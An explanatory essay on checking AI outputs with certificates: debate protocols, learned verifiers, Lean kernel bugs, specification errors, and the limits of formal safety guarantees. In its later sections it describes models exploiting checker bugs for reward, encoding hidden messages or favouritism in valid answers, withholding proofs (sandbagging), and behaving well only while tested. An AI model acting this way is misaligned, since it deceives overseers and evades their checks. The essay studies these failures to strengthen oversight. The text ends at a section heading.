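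In their version, the verifier's penalty is its highest probability of error on any true claim plus its highest on any false one. The prover tries to get both true and false claims accepted. If the verifier commits first, the approximate equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems. This nearly restates the definitions of soundness and completeness, and the hard part is reaching such an equilibrium. Training can reduce the worst error among a finite set of examples, but the error on another claim may be higher.

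Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on programming problems. Each problem came with a working solution and one into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier's accuracy improved most under the protocols that let it question either one prover or two provers that could not communicate. These protocols improved accuracy by around 11 per cent over a verifier trained alone.

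To estimate worst-case behaviour, Hammond and Adam-Day ran every test item ten times and counted the items on which the verifier was wrong all ten times. The count was lowest when the verifier questioned two provers. A later change to the training procedure made the lone verifier much more accurate too, so part of the original advantage over it came from how they had trained it. They write that their methods should not be understood as guaranteeing safety, and that training a strong model to mislead a weaker one could produce a model that is good at manipulating people.

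### Debate

Some tasks follow a plan that anyone can carry out, except for certain steps that require a person's judgement. For example, reviewing a contract might involve deciding whether a competent lawyer would accept each clause. The sumcheck protocol needs the whole computation as a formula, and nobody has a formula for a lawyer's judgement. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how.

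In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose debater A claims to know the result of a plan with about a million steps. A states the result at the halfway point, and debater B says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the chosen half. After 20 rounds one step remains, because 2^20 is just over a million, and the judge checks only that step. If A was right, B has no false step to lead the judge to. The record of the debate is a certificate produced by two provers, and it convinces the judge because B had an incentive to expose a mistake but couldn't find one.

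This argument assumes that B can find the mistake if there is one. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), debate also requires that the two models be equally capable, that they have an incentive to debate properly, and that one of them be truthful. The last condition depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

Experiments with people and with model judges give debate limited support. According to Zhang and colleagues, judges do better when they hear a debate than when they question a single model that has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a 2024 comparison that found the same, but there debate added relatively little to what the judge could do alone.

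### Arguments that hide their flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how debate can fail even when both debaters know that an argument is wrong. Suppose debater A claims that RSA-2048, the product of two secret primes, is prime. Both debaters can use fast tests to learn that it isn't, but these tests don't reveal the factors. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Debater B knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but has to say which. A then divides the range B chose into smaller ones, and the process repeats. To win, B would have to factor RSA-2048.

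B could run the fast test in front of the judge here, but the rules only allow B to attack one of A's claims. Other arguments of this kind may have no fast test. Researchers call arguments of this kind obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that they arose unplanned in Beth Barnes's debate experiments, which she described in 2020.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by giving up the repeated division. A has to write out the whole argument in advance, down to steps that a person could judge. B goes through the same plan and points to a step that A got wrong, and the judge examines only that step. To defend the claim about RSA-2048, A would have to write out more than 10^300 trial divisions. An honest debater only has to carry out the plan. Under suitable assumptions, the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the plan.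 One of the paper's theorems was also checked in Lean.

The drawback of this approach is that it requires the full argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare it to software whose programmer has to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any objection in advance. In ordinary debate, the two sides can go straight to the part in dispute.

### Prover-estimator debate

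Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol, first published in 2025, that still divides claims repeatedly but no longer requires the second debater to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each is to be true and how these probabilities relate. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She gains only if she is right about the direction of his error.

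Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 90 per cent. He gives her overall conclusion a probability of zero, because it needs all ten to be true and he knows one is false. In a simplified version with one round, suppose Alice says that 90 per cent is too low for one subclaim. She gains 0.1 if a human judge finds it true and loses 0.9 if the judge finds it false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" would also average zero, so her obfuscated argument gains her nothing on average, because she can't locate the flaw either.

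The full protocol has several rounds. Each round except the last compares Bob's earlier estimate with his estimates for the next set of subclaims, and only the last round uses human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average gain from a wrong answer small and takes not much more computation than hers. How much more depends on the number of subclaims per round, *q*, because the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), which is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten.

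An exact checker works against every prover, whereas this theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists for each Alice, and training still has to find him. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions.

Suppose Alice is honest and her conclusion requires 100 subclaims to all be true. Bob can call each one 99 per cent likely and still deny the conclusion by insisting that exactly one is false. Alice knows that all 100 are true, but she can gain only 0.01 by pointing to any one of them. The theorem's guarantee that Alice benefits from honesty therefore applies only to stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

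A conclusion that needs 100 subclaims has ρ = 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to take a quarter off the probability of each favourable study, leaving it at 75 per cent, which gives Alice a sizeable error to point to. Here ρ = 4.

Smaller steps do not remove the difficulty. If Alice splits her 100 subclaims in two at each of seven levels, with ρ = 2 at every level, the theorem guarantees her an average reward of only 1/2^8, or 1/256. Bob's estimates must be accurate enough to detect a reward that small, and his work grows with the square of the accuracy.

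If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The researchers consider stability a natural requirement where human judgements are imprecise, and they advise being suspicious of any conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements being exactly right. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error.

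In the theorems for both kinds of debate, the human's answers define what is correct. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of clause, a perfect debate will reliably reproduce their error.

### Spot-checking human judgements

Chen and colleagues cite a proof that a single prover is not enough in general. If any one of a million human answers could change the result of a plan, the checker has to confirm all of them.

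The method therefore applies to robust plans, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements is wrong. Suppose a plan calls for 2,000 judgements and its result can change only if more than 5 per cent of them are wrong. A prover who wants a false result then has to falsify more than 100 judgements. If the checker asks a person to make 59 of the judgements, chosen at random, the chance of missing every false one is below 0.95^59, or about 4.9 per cent.

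Later questions can depend on earlier answers, so a dishonest prover could also ask the wrong questions and answer them truthfully. To prevent this, the protocol makes the prover commit to a checksum of all the questions and answers, and then prove that each question follows from the plan and the previous answers.

Chen and colleagues argue that any plan relying on fallible people ought to be robust anyway, and that taking the majority answer from several people can help make it so. This works for random slips, but a claim like "every clause in this contract is acceptable" is still false if a single clause is bad. Chen and colleagues use contracts to illustrate the need for oversight, but sampling is unsuitable for a contract with one ruinous clause.

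### When the person is the checker

In the theorems about debate, an algorithm runs the checks and occasionally consults a person, whose answer is right by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead have the person run the checks, and they allow for mistakes. In their conference schedule example, each random check exposes a conflict with probability at least 1/*J*, where *J* is the number of requirements.

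With *J* = 10, a schedule that breaks one requirement passes a single check with probability 0.9. It passes *n* independent checks with probability 0.9^*n*:

- After 28 checks, the probability is 5.2 per cent.
- After 29 checks, it is 4.7 per cent.

So the organiser needs 29 passed checks to cut the chance of false acceptance to 5 per cent. Checking each of the ten requirements once would give a certain answer with less work. Random checks save effort when a single error is likely to show up in any check, as in Freivalds' test of a matrix product, where five passes cut the chance of accepting a wrong product to about 3 per cent.

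Suppose the organiser does each check correctly only 95 per cent of the time. In the worst case for soundness, the schedule passes every check the organiser gets wrong. A faulty schedule then fails a check with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and the organiser needs 31 passes instead of 29.

Checking errors affect a faultless schedule far more, because one failed check leads to rejection and a tired organiser may misread the times and see a conflict that isn't there. If every botched check of a good schedule ends in a failure, the schedule passes all 31 checks with probability 0.95^31, or about 20 per cent. Every further check lowers the chance of accepting a bad schedule but raises the chance of rejecting a good one. With 99 per cent reliability, 29 checks are enough, and a good schedule passes them all with probability 75 per cent.

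Zhang and colleagues count the model's failures in the same way, since an honest model may cite the wrong record. For each round, they multiply the probability that the model answers adequately by the probability that the person checks correctly. The product over all rounds is the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim.

For some tasks, only one length of review is acceptable. In one example, a person checking a claimed matrix product should accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones. Four rounds of Freivalds' test accept 6.5 per cent of false claims, five rounds meet both targets, and six rounds reject too many true claims. Multiplying the matrices directly would be an exact check, but the person is assumed to do it correctly only 93.8 per cent of the time, so it misses the first target.

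These reliability figures are assumptions, and nobody has measured them in people. Zhang and colleagues point out that a success rate averaged over many reviewers would not be enough, because the theorem requires a minimum rate that holds in every round and against every prover. A dishonest model could give accurate answers in a form that makes the reviewer more likely to make mistakes. The reviewer can base questions on the conversation, as long as a known share of the rounds is reserved for random checks from a fixed list.

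### Soundness against the attacks somebody tried

Kirchner and colleagues define soundness for their verifier only against provers from the same family of models, and could not establish even that. They trained three kinds of attacker. After the first round, none of them exploited verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three could still exploit verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's power until four rounds later. The researchers call these tests "far from complete". When a developer releases a stronger prover, somebody has to attack the verifier again.

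The rule that a model's accuracy is at least its verifiability minus the soundness error also no longer gives a usable guarantee. Zhang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions against Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 6 per cent of them, and 9 per cent when Sonnet was told that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence. Neither figure can be used as the soundness error, because another strategy might succeed more often. Even if all 198 attempts had failed, that would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that this strategy works less than about 1.5 per cent of the time on such questions.

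Repeating the check also helps less with a learned verifier. Freivalds' test draws new random numbers each time, but a learned verifier that misses a certain kind of mistake is likely to miss it again.

A measured rate may not hold for other questions either. When Sonnet gave its own answers to the science questions, Haiku accepted 67 per cent of the correct ones and 15 per cent of the wrong ones without any revision. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, it accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. The difference on the harder set could be chance, but acceptance was no longer evidence that an answer on that set was right.

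A learned verifier with a low measured error can still be useful for catching ordinary mistakes, which nobody has designed to get past it. But training a prover to pass the verifier amounts to searching for wrong answers that the verifier accepts. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for the verifier's score, they could often continue training until fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were correct.

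## Errors in the checker and in the specification

The main argument for certificates is that a small exact checker is easier to trust than a large model. A learned verifier weakens this argument because it makes mistakes. But exact checkers can also have bugs. In July 2026 the proof assistant Lean accepted a false disproof of a famous conjecture. Even a correct checker can mislead its users if the statement it confirms differs from the one they have in mind.

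### How a kernel checks a proof

People and AI models usually write Lean proofs with tactics, commands such as "simplify this" or "split this into cases". Lean uses these commands to build a proof term, a single expression that spells out every logical step. Lean's kernel then checks the term. If a faulty tactic produces a bad term, the kernel should reject it, so tactics are not part of the trusted base.

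The kernel treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair that consists of a proof of A and a proof of B. To prove "if A and B, then B and A", we need a function that takes such a pair *h* and swaps its parts:

*h* ↦ (second(*h*), first(*h*))

The kernel computes the type of each piece. Since *h* proves "A and B", second(*h*) proves B and first(*h*) proves A, so the new pair proves "B and A", as required. If we had forgotten to swap the parts, the pair would prove "A and B", and the kernel would reject it because the types would not match.

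A few hundred lines of code could handle rules like these. But Lean's kernel also lets users define new kinds of data, such as trees in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. It generates rules for reasoning about each new kind of data, and it must reject definitions that would lead to a contradiction. This takes much more code, and the official kernel has several thousand lines of C++. A forum question, *Coq trusted kernel code size*, cites figures of 18,000 lines and about one critical bug a year for Coq.

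Even so, a kernel is tiny compared with what it checks. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines. The drawback of relying on so little code is that one bug can make every statement provable. Suppose the kernel accepts both P and "not P". For any statement Q, "P or Q" follows from P, and since "not P" rules out P, Q follows.

According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. For Lean 4, developers added features to the kernel to make it faster, including arithmetic on large numbers and direct support for nested data such as the trees above.

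### Independent kernels and Comparator

A proof term is data, so a second program can check it. Chris Bailey wrote a kernel called nanoda in Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean itself. The Lean project hosts these and others on a public site where anyone can submit a kernel. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug.

A second kernel does not help if someone tampers with the proof before it reaches that kernel. Lean files can contain metaprograms, small programs that run while Lean processes the file, and a malicious one can interfere with Lean from inside. Participants in the discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) collected earlier cases. In 2023 Jannis Limperg used a metaprogram to "prove" a contradiction, and Lean's command for listing a proof's assumptions did not reveal the trick. In 2025 a reader found that some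 of the proofs published with the AI model DeepSeek-Prover V2 were false. These proofs relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that sometimes let a failed tactic pass without a warning.

Comparator, the tool that compares OpenAI's proofs with their challenge files, is a response to such cases. It has a kernel recheck the submitted proof outside the process that built it. The challenge file states the theorem without a proof, and the comparison is meaningful only if someone trustworthy wrote the file. In December 2025, Rute worried that hardly anyone had used Comparator yet, and wanted it "battle-tested" before people needed it.

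### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. The official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the Lean developers had a fix within an hour. They released a corrected version the same day. Its release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warned that the bug also affected Comparator users.

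The two kernels had failed for unrelated reasons. The official one left out a check on part of certain nested definitions. Nanoda made that check but left out a different one, and the disproof exploited both gaps. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its developers had fixed it, only a week before the Lean report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs were discovered then because models had become strong enough to find them.

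De Moura concluded that checking proofs with independent kernels still works, since the attack needed two separate bugs, but that users have to keep all the kernels up to date. The kernels also have to be truly independent. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of the design. He is proving lean4lean correct, and de Moura says the proof would have exposed the bug once it reached nested definitions.

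In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, says he thinks Lean's kernel does too much. In set theory or simple type theory, developers can construct recursive data from a few basic principles. This is laborious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's designers built the rules for such data into the kernel, and the bug was in that part of it.

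Paulson also doubts that stored proof terms are worth the memory. Robin Milner showed decades ago how a programming language can ensure that only the kernel's functions create theorems, so the proofs don't need to be kept. Paulson considers a second kernel a constant burden that fails along with the first. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

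Two days later, de Moura gave part of an answer in his postmortem. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched the official kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and found further mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Nobody had submitted a false theorem that relied on those mistakes, so Paulson's claim still holds in a narrow sense, but a second kernel would have stopped such a theorem. De Moura also argues that a kernel must be able to check a finished proof in a separate process, because an attacker can alter files or memory without using Lean's normal interface. That argument is stronger when the proof comes from an unfamiliar AI model than from a colleague.

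### What the other bugs mean for trust

AI systems found several more bugs in Lean that summer. Three days before Kumar published his disproof, the developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Comparator users were safe from it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies the six corrections that followed OpenAI's search: three for soundness bugs, one for a possible soundness bug, and two for problems not known to affect soundness. Only one of the six affected Comparator users, and running nanoda as well would have protected them. More kernel corrections followed on 21 August, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

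*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a false proof of a few lines. The fault this time was outside the kernel. Lean can speed up a proof by running compiled code and trusting the result, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. For one text function, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different results on an extreme input, and this led to a contradiction. Lean's list of assumptions did show that the proof relied on compiled code, so a careful reader could have rejected it.

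How much these bugs should lower confidence in older proofs depends on who wrote the proofs. The kernel bugs in de Moura's postmortem can be triggered only when a metaprogram sends a malformed definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's normal interface would catch it first. A mathematician is unlikely to do this by accident, but an AI model rewarded for every accepted proof has an incentive to do it. Soundness against every prover therefore matters more as models get better at finding bugs.

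The same abilities also help repair the checker. Once somebody finds a kernel bug, developers can correct it in a few lines, add a test and recheck every stored proof. They have no comparable way to correct an error in how a large model reasons. By October 2026 Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, has a proof of consistency, much as the verified SAT checkers have proofs of soundness. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

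The consistency proof depends on the assumption that a certain set theory is consistent, and by another of Gödel's theorems some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The compiler could also introduce errors into con-leche, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions in the same way.

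### Proofs of the wrong statement

In an older mailing-list discussion with Matthias Schmalz and others, Paulson wrote that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models. In those cases the proof is valid, but the result is of little use.

As an example of a faulty specification, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose we state it, for even numbers *n* from 6 upwards, as saying that there are primes *p* and *q* such that (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0. With ordinary subtraction, this would be correct, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the statement for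 every *n*. Karazoupis's version used this kind of subtraction, and all six kernel checks in the online version of Comparator accepted the proof. He tested 999,998 even numbers, and the pair (3, 3) gave the right sum only for 6.

The kernels worked correctly here, and adding a seventh would not have helped. The same is true when someone redefines a familiar symbol. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven small Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Some of the tricks show up in the list of assumptions or when a separate kernel rechecks the file. But three of the files change the meaning of a symbol or a definition and pass every automatic check, so a person has to read the definitions to notice.

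A formal proof may also fail to match the written one. OpenAI announced that its models had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists the result, for fluids subject to an outside force, among the theorems with formal proofs. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the formal Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

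This does not cast doubt on the theorem if its formal statement is right, because Lean accepts any valid proof of it. But a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument, or reuse part of it, can't assume that Lean has checked it. An AI model that translates a flawed argument may repair or replace the flawed part without saying so, to get the result accepted. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no algorithm can do it for every text. People can still settle the meaning of one short statement.

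### Comparing the formal theorem with the intended one

A small difference in wording can make a true statement false. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. A Lean version written for "natural numbers" would be false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

Checking a proof starts with confirming that Lean accepted the whole file. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a computer scientist who was convinced he had solved a major problem because Lean had marked only a few errors in his proof. Someone then has to examine the assumptions and read the statement, including every definition it depends on. Rute recommends challenge files that use only definitions from Mathlib, which many people have already examined. That isn't always possible. In late 2025,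 Google DeepMind's collection of formally stated open problems still had more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that Mathlib lacked.

A reader can test an unfamiliar definition as well as read it. A correct definition of "prime" should include 7 and exclude 1, and the reader should be able to prove familiar facts about primes from it. Trying a few numbers also exposes the false Goldbach statement, since 3 + 3 is not 20.

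In an older discussion with Makarius and others, Paulson suggested that proofs should be readable, so that a mathematician could inspect them without software. Nobody will read 13 million lines that way, but the statement of a famous theorem may fit on a page, and many experts will look at it. Timothy Chow, a participant in the discussion that Rute started, considers an obscure lemma in a new paper much harder to check, because a referee working alone would have to confirm that the formal version matches it.

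Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that about 45 per cent of the papers OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. According to the post, such code is a valuable signal only after tests that nobody had yet run systematically on this collection.

### lean-zip and the properties nobody wrote down

The same problem arises with programs. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data.

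A programmer then had a Claude agent attack lean-zip over a weekend, as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find any that cause a failure. In more than 105 million runs over about 19 hours, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

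One bug was in the part that reads archive files, which the agents had never verified. It relied on the size stated in a file for its contents, so a tiny file that stated an enormous size could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the runtime could reserve far too little and then write past the end of it. That bug affected every version of Lean up to then.

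These results are strong evidence that verification works for the code it covers, since compression libraries have a long history of memory errors. They also show how much a theorem can leave out. The compression theorem would be true of a program that returned its input unchanged. It also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, while an attacker would send other data. The agents proved other properties too, but none about reading archives. A user who hears that a program is "verified" needs to know which theorems its developers proved and which parts of the program they cover.

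Most users would have objected to the archive crash as soon as they saw it. A requirement like "never reserve more memory than the file could need" is easy to formalise once someone has thought of it. Attacks and testing are good ways to find missing requirements, and the developers can then prove that the program meets them.

### Specifying safety in the physical world

The runtime bug came from a false assumption about software, but assumptions about hardware can also fail. In a mailing-list discussion of Linux bugs, Coopersmith (2026) pointed to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that became public in 2018. Processors were running some instructions before it was clear whether they were needed, and attackers could use the traces this left to read secrets. Formal proofs about software gave no protection, because the processors did not behave as the proofs assumed.

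Guaranteed Safe AI, the proposal to certify AI systems against a mathematical model of their surroundings, would need to model things much less orderly than processors, which people design in detail. In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are always about symbols and that the most feared AI threats are too complex to model. For example, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require modeling how it affects cells, immune systems and whole populations. Even a perfect model would require measurements of the present state of the world that are more detailed than anyone can collect.

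Dickson also thinks that guarantees about physical systems would lose much of what makes certificates attractive. Anyone can check the factors of RSA-896 at home. But if an AI system supplies a proof that a factory is safe, a user who checks the proof doesn't learn whether the factory matches the description in it. Somebody has to inspect the pipes and valves and trust the instruments used.

Supporters, including Dalrymple and Ammann, accept that a guarantee holds only relative to the model. They reply that engineers certify aircraft and bridges with imperfect models, and that a model can include uncertainty. In the earlier controller example, the certificate was based on a model in which a machine's distance from its target changes from *x* to −0.8*x* at each step. A model that includes uncertainty could allow any factor between −0.7 and −0.9. The function *x*² would then fall to at most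 0.81*x*² per step, so the certificate would still hold, and it would cover every machine whose factor is in that range.

The supporters' second safeguard is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup controller if the measurements no longer fit the model. Suppose the real factor is −1.1, and the sensor can be wrong by half a centimetre in either direction. If it reads 10 centimetres and then −11, the true factor must be at least 1 in size, which shows that the model is wrong. If it reads 1 centimetre and then −1.1, the true factor could be anywhere from −0.4 to −3.2, so the readings don't show whether the model is wrong. The swing grows by a tenth at each step and has to reach about 5 centimetres before they can. Starting from 1 centimetre, that takes 17 steps, even if the readings are exact.

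For many machines, a 5-centimetre swing does no harm and the backup controller has plenty of time. The critics' examples are different, because a released pathogen can't be recalled once the measurements show that the model was wrong. Unlike a bridge, an AI system that searches for the best plan within a model may also favour plans that look good only because of the model's errors.

Supporters can respond by limiting what the system may do. A gatekeeper could approve only actions whose effects the world model covers, such as switching operations in a power grid. That would make the guarantee more believable but rule out many uses people want advanced AI for, including open-ended advice and most scientific research. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 for relying on the laws of physics, which no AI system can break, for example by building hardware that erases its keys when someone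 tampers with it. A proof about such hardware needs a much smaller world model than a proof about an epidemic, though someone still has to confirm that the manufactured chip matches its design.

Both sides agree that proofs can help secure software and some well-understood machines. They disagree about whether proofs can cover the situations in which powerful AI would be most dangerous, and so far nobody has a world model that would settle this for a case like the DNA sequence. The newsletter *July–October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that even where proofs can help, the large investments in formal methods, especially Lean, will not make AI systems more secure unless people apply the new tools to that problem.

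## What a valid certificate leaves open about hidden goals

If the checker has no bugs and the specification matches exactly what the user meant, soundness holds for every prover, whatever its goals. This protects the user against false claims from a hostile model, but it also means that an accepted certificate gives no sign of whether the model is hostile.

A checker receives only the answer and the certificate. If a helpful model and a model with a hidden goal both submit the factors of RSA-896, they submit the same 270 digits, so the checker has to treat them alike. A valid certificate would be evidence about a model's goals only if models with different goals produced valid certificates at different rates. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is hostile, and either kind of model would supply a valid certificate 96 per cent of the time. The chance would still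 be 10 per cent after one valid certificate or a thousand.

### Choosing among valid answers

A company has ten orders to place with two suppliers, A and B. Both charge the same, and either could deliver any of the orders on time. The company asks a model for an allocation that meets every deadline and stays within budget. All 2^10 = 1,024 possible allocations meet this specification, so the model has 10 bits of choice. If it has a hidden goal of enriching supplier A, it can give A all ten orders and still attach a valid certificate.

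The model could also use its choice to send a message to anyone who can see which supplier got what, encoding one bit in each order. At one allocation per working day, that comes to about 2,500 bits a year, or roughly 300 characters of text.

If the model had tossed a coin for each order, A would get all ten only once in 1,024 times, so somebody might notice. A would get seven or more about 17 per cent of the time, which is no reason for suspicion. But if A got 350 of the year's first 500 orders, chance would no longer be a believable explanation. The company can find favouritism in a long record even when every certificate in it is valid, but it has to know which pattern to look for, and a well-encrypted message looks just like coin tosses.

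Amit and colleagues allow for questions with many correct answers in the general version of their definition. Soundness then excludes only incorrect answers. They also allow for nearly correct answers, and their example is counting the primes up to a given number below a billion. If a user accepts any count within 500 of the true one, up to 1,001 answers qualify, and the model has almost as much choice as it had with the ten orders.

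The greatest common divisor leaves the model no such choice, because 18 is the only correct answer for 252 and 198. But the proof can vary, since the coefficients 4 and −5 work and so do 15 and −19 (15 × 252 − 19 × 198 = 3,780 − 3,762 = 18). Adding 11 to the first coefficient and subtracting 14 from the second never changes the result, because 11 × 252 = 14 × 198. If the checker accepts coefficients of up to a million in size, the model can choose from about 143,000 pairs, which gives it 17 bits of choice. Nobody needs the coefficients after a program has checked them, so the program can remove this choice by deleting them and passing on only the number 18.

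The same goes for a SAT solver that reports "unsatisfiable". The proof log may fill petabytes and could have taken countless other forms, but the user keeps a single word. (The checker still has to read the log, so a hostile prover could use it to exploit a bug in the checker.)

### Leaving the model nothing to choose

The company could tighten its specification to require that each supplier get between four and six orders, which would leave 672 of the 1,024 allocations. The model could then favour A only slightly, although it could still give A the most profitable orders. It could also still encode 9.4 of the original ten bits of a hidden message in its choice of allocation, so a rule that works well against favouritism may do almost nothing to prevent hidden messages.

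A stricter remedy is to require one particular valid answer, called the canonical answer. If we write each allocation as a row of ten letters, one per order, the canonical answer could be the valid row that comes first alphabetically. Here that would be AAAAAAAAAA, which is also the corrupt model's hidden goal. The company can avoid this by tossing a coin for each order to decide which of the two letters comes first in that position. Christiano's 2010 post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* proposed the general idea of leaving a hostile prover no choice between valid answers, though he later conceded that his full scheme doesn't work.

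Certifying that an answer is canonical can be much harder than certifying that it is valid. A checker can confirm that an allocation is valid by going through the requirements once, but confirming that it is the first valid one requires evidence that no earlier allocation is valid. Claims that something does not exist may lack short certificates.

For a SAT formula with variables x, y and z, let false come before true, and suppose the model's solution makes x false and both y and z true. To show that this is the first solution, the model must supply two refutations:

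- No solution makes both x and y false.
- No solution makes x false, y true and z false.

In general, the model needs one refutation for every variable that is true in its solution. SAT solvers can produce these refutations for many practical formulas, but the proof for a one-line solution may take up gigabytes. A rule such as "the shortest program that meets the specification" is even harder to certify. To rule out a shorter program, the model may have to prove that the program runs forever, and some programs that run forever have no such proof.

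### Withheld certificates

Soundness limits which claims a prover can get accepted, but it doesn't require the prover to supply a proof. Suppose the company asks the model to prove that each supplier's valve meets a safety standard, and both valves do. The model proves it for A's valve but reports that it could not find a proof for B's, so the company buys from A. The model has decided the purchase, even though the only claim the company accepted was true.

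When a certificate is missing, the claim may be false, or the model may have failed to find a proof or withheld one. Completeness doesn't show which, since it guarantees only that every true claim has a certificate. A low success rate doesn't distinguish a model that can't find proofs from one that withholds them. Amit and colleagues' small model often gave the right GCD without an acceptable proof, presumably because it was bad at finding coefficients, but a model that was "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming) could have the same success rate.

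The company can ask other models. If one of them proves that B's valve is safe, the company has its answer, but it still doesn't know whether the first model was dishonest or just weaker. With SAT formulas, the user can at least tell that a model has failed if it supplies neither a solution nor a refutation, because every formula has one or the other.

A better test of motive is to build problems with known proofs and write each one twice, changing only the supplier's name. If the model proves 95 of 100 claims about supplier A's valves but only 60 of the same claims about supplier B's, inability can't explain the difference. But the tester has to guess that the supplier's name matters, and a model that recognises the test can behave well until it is over.

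Inspecting the model could help, because a model that has found a proof and withheld it may differ internally from one that never found it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes effectively detect sabotage, as well as deception that a model does not put into words. But a probe that detects no sabotage would not prove that the model tried its best.

### Conduct outside the certified task
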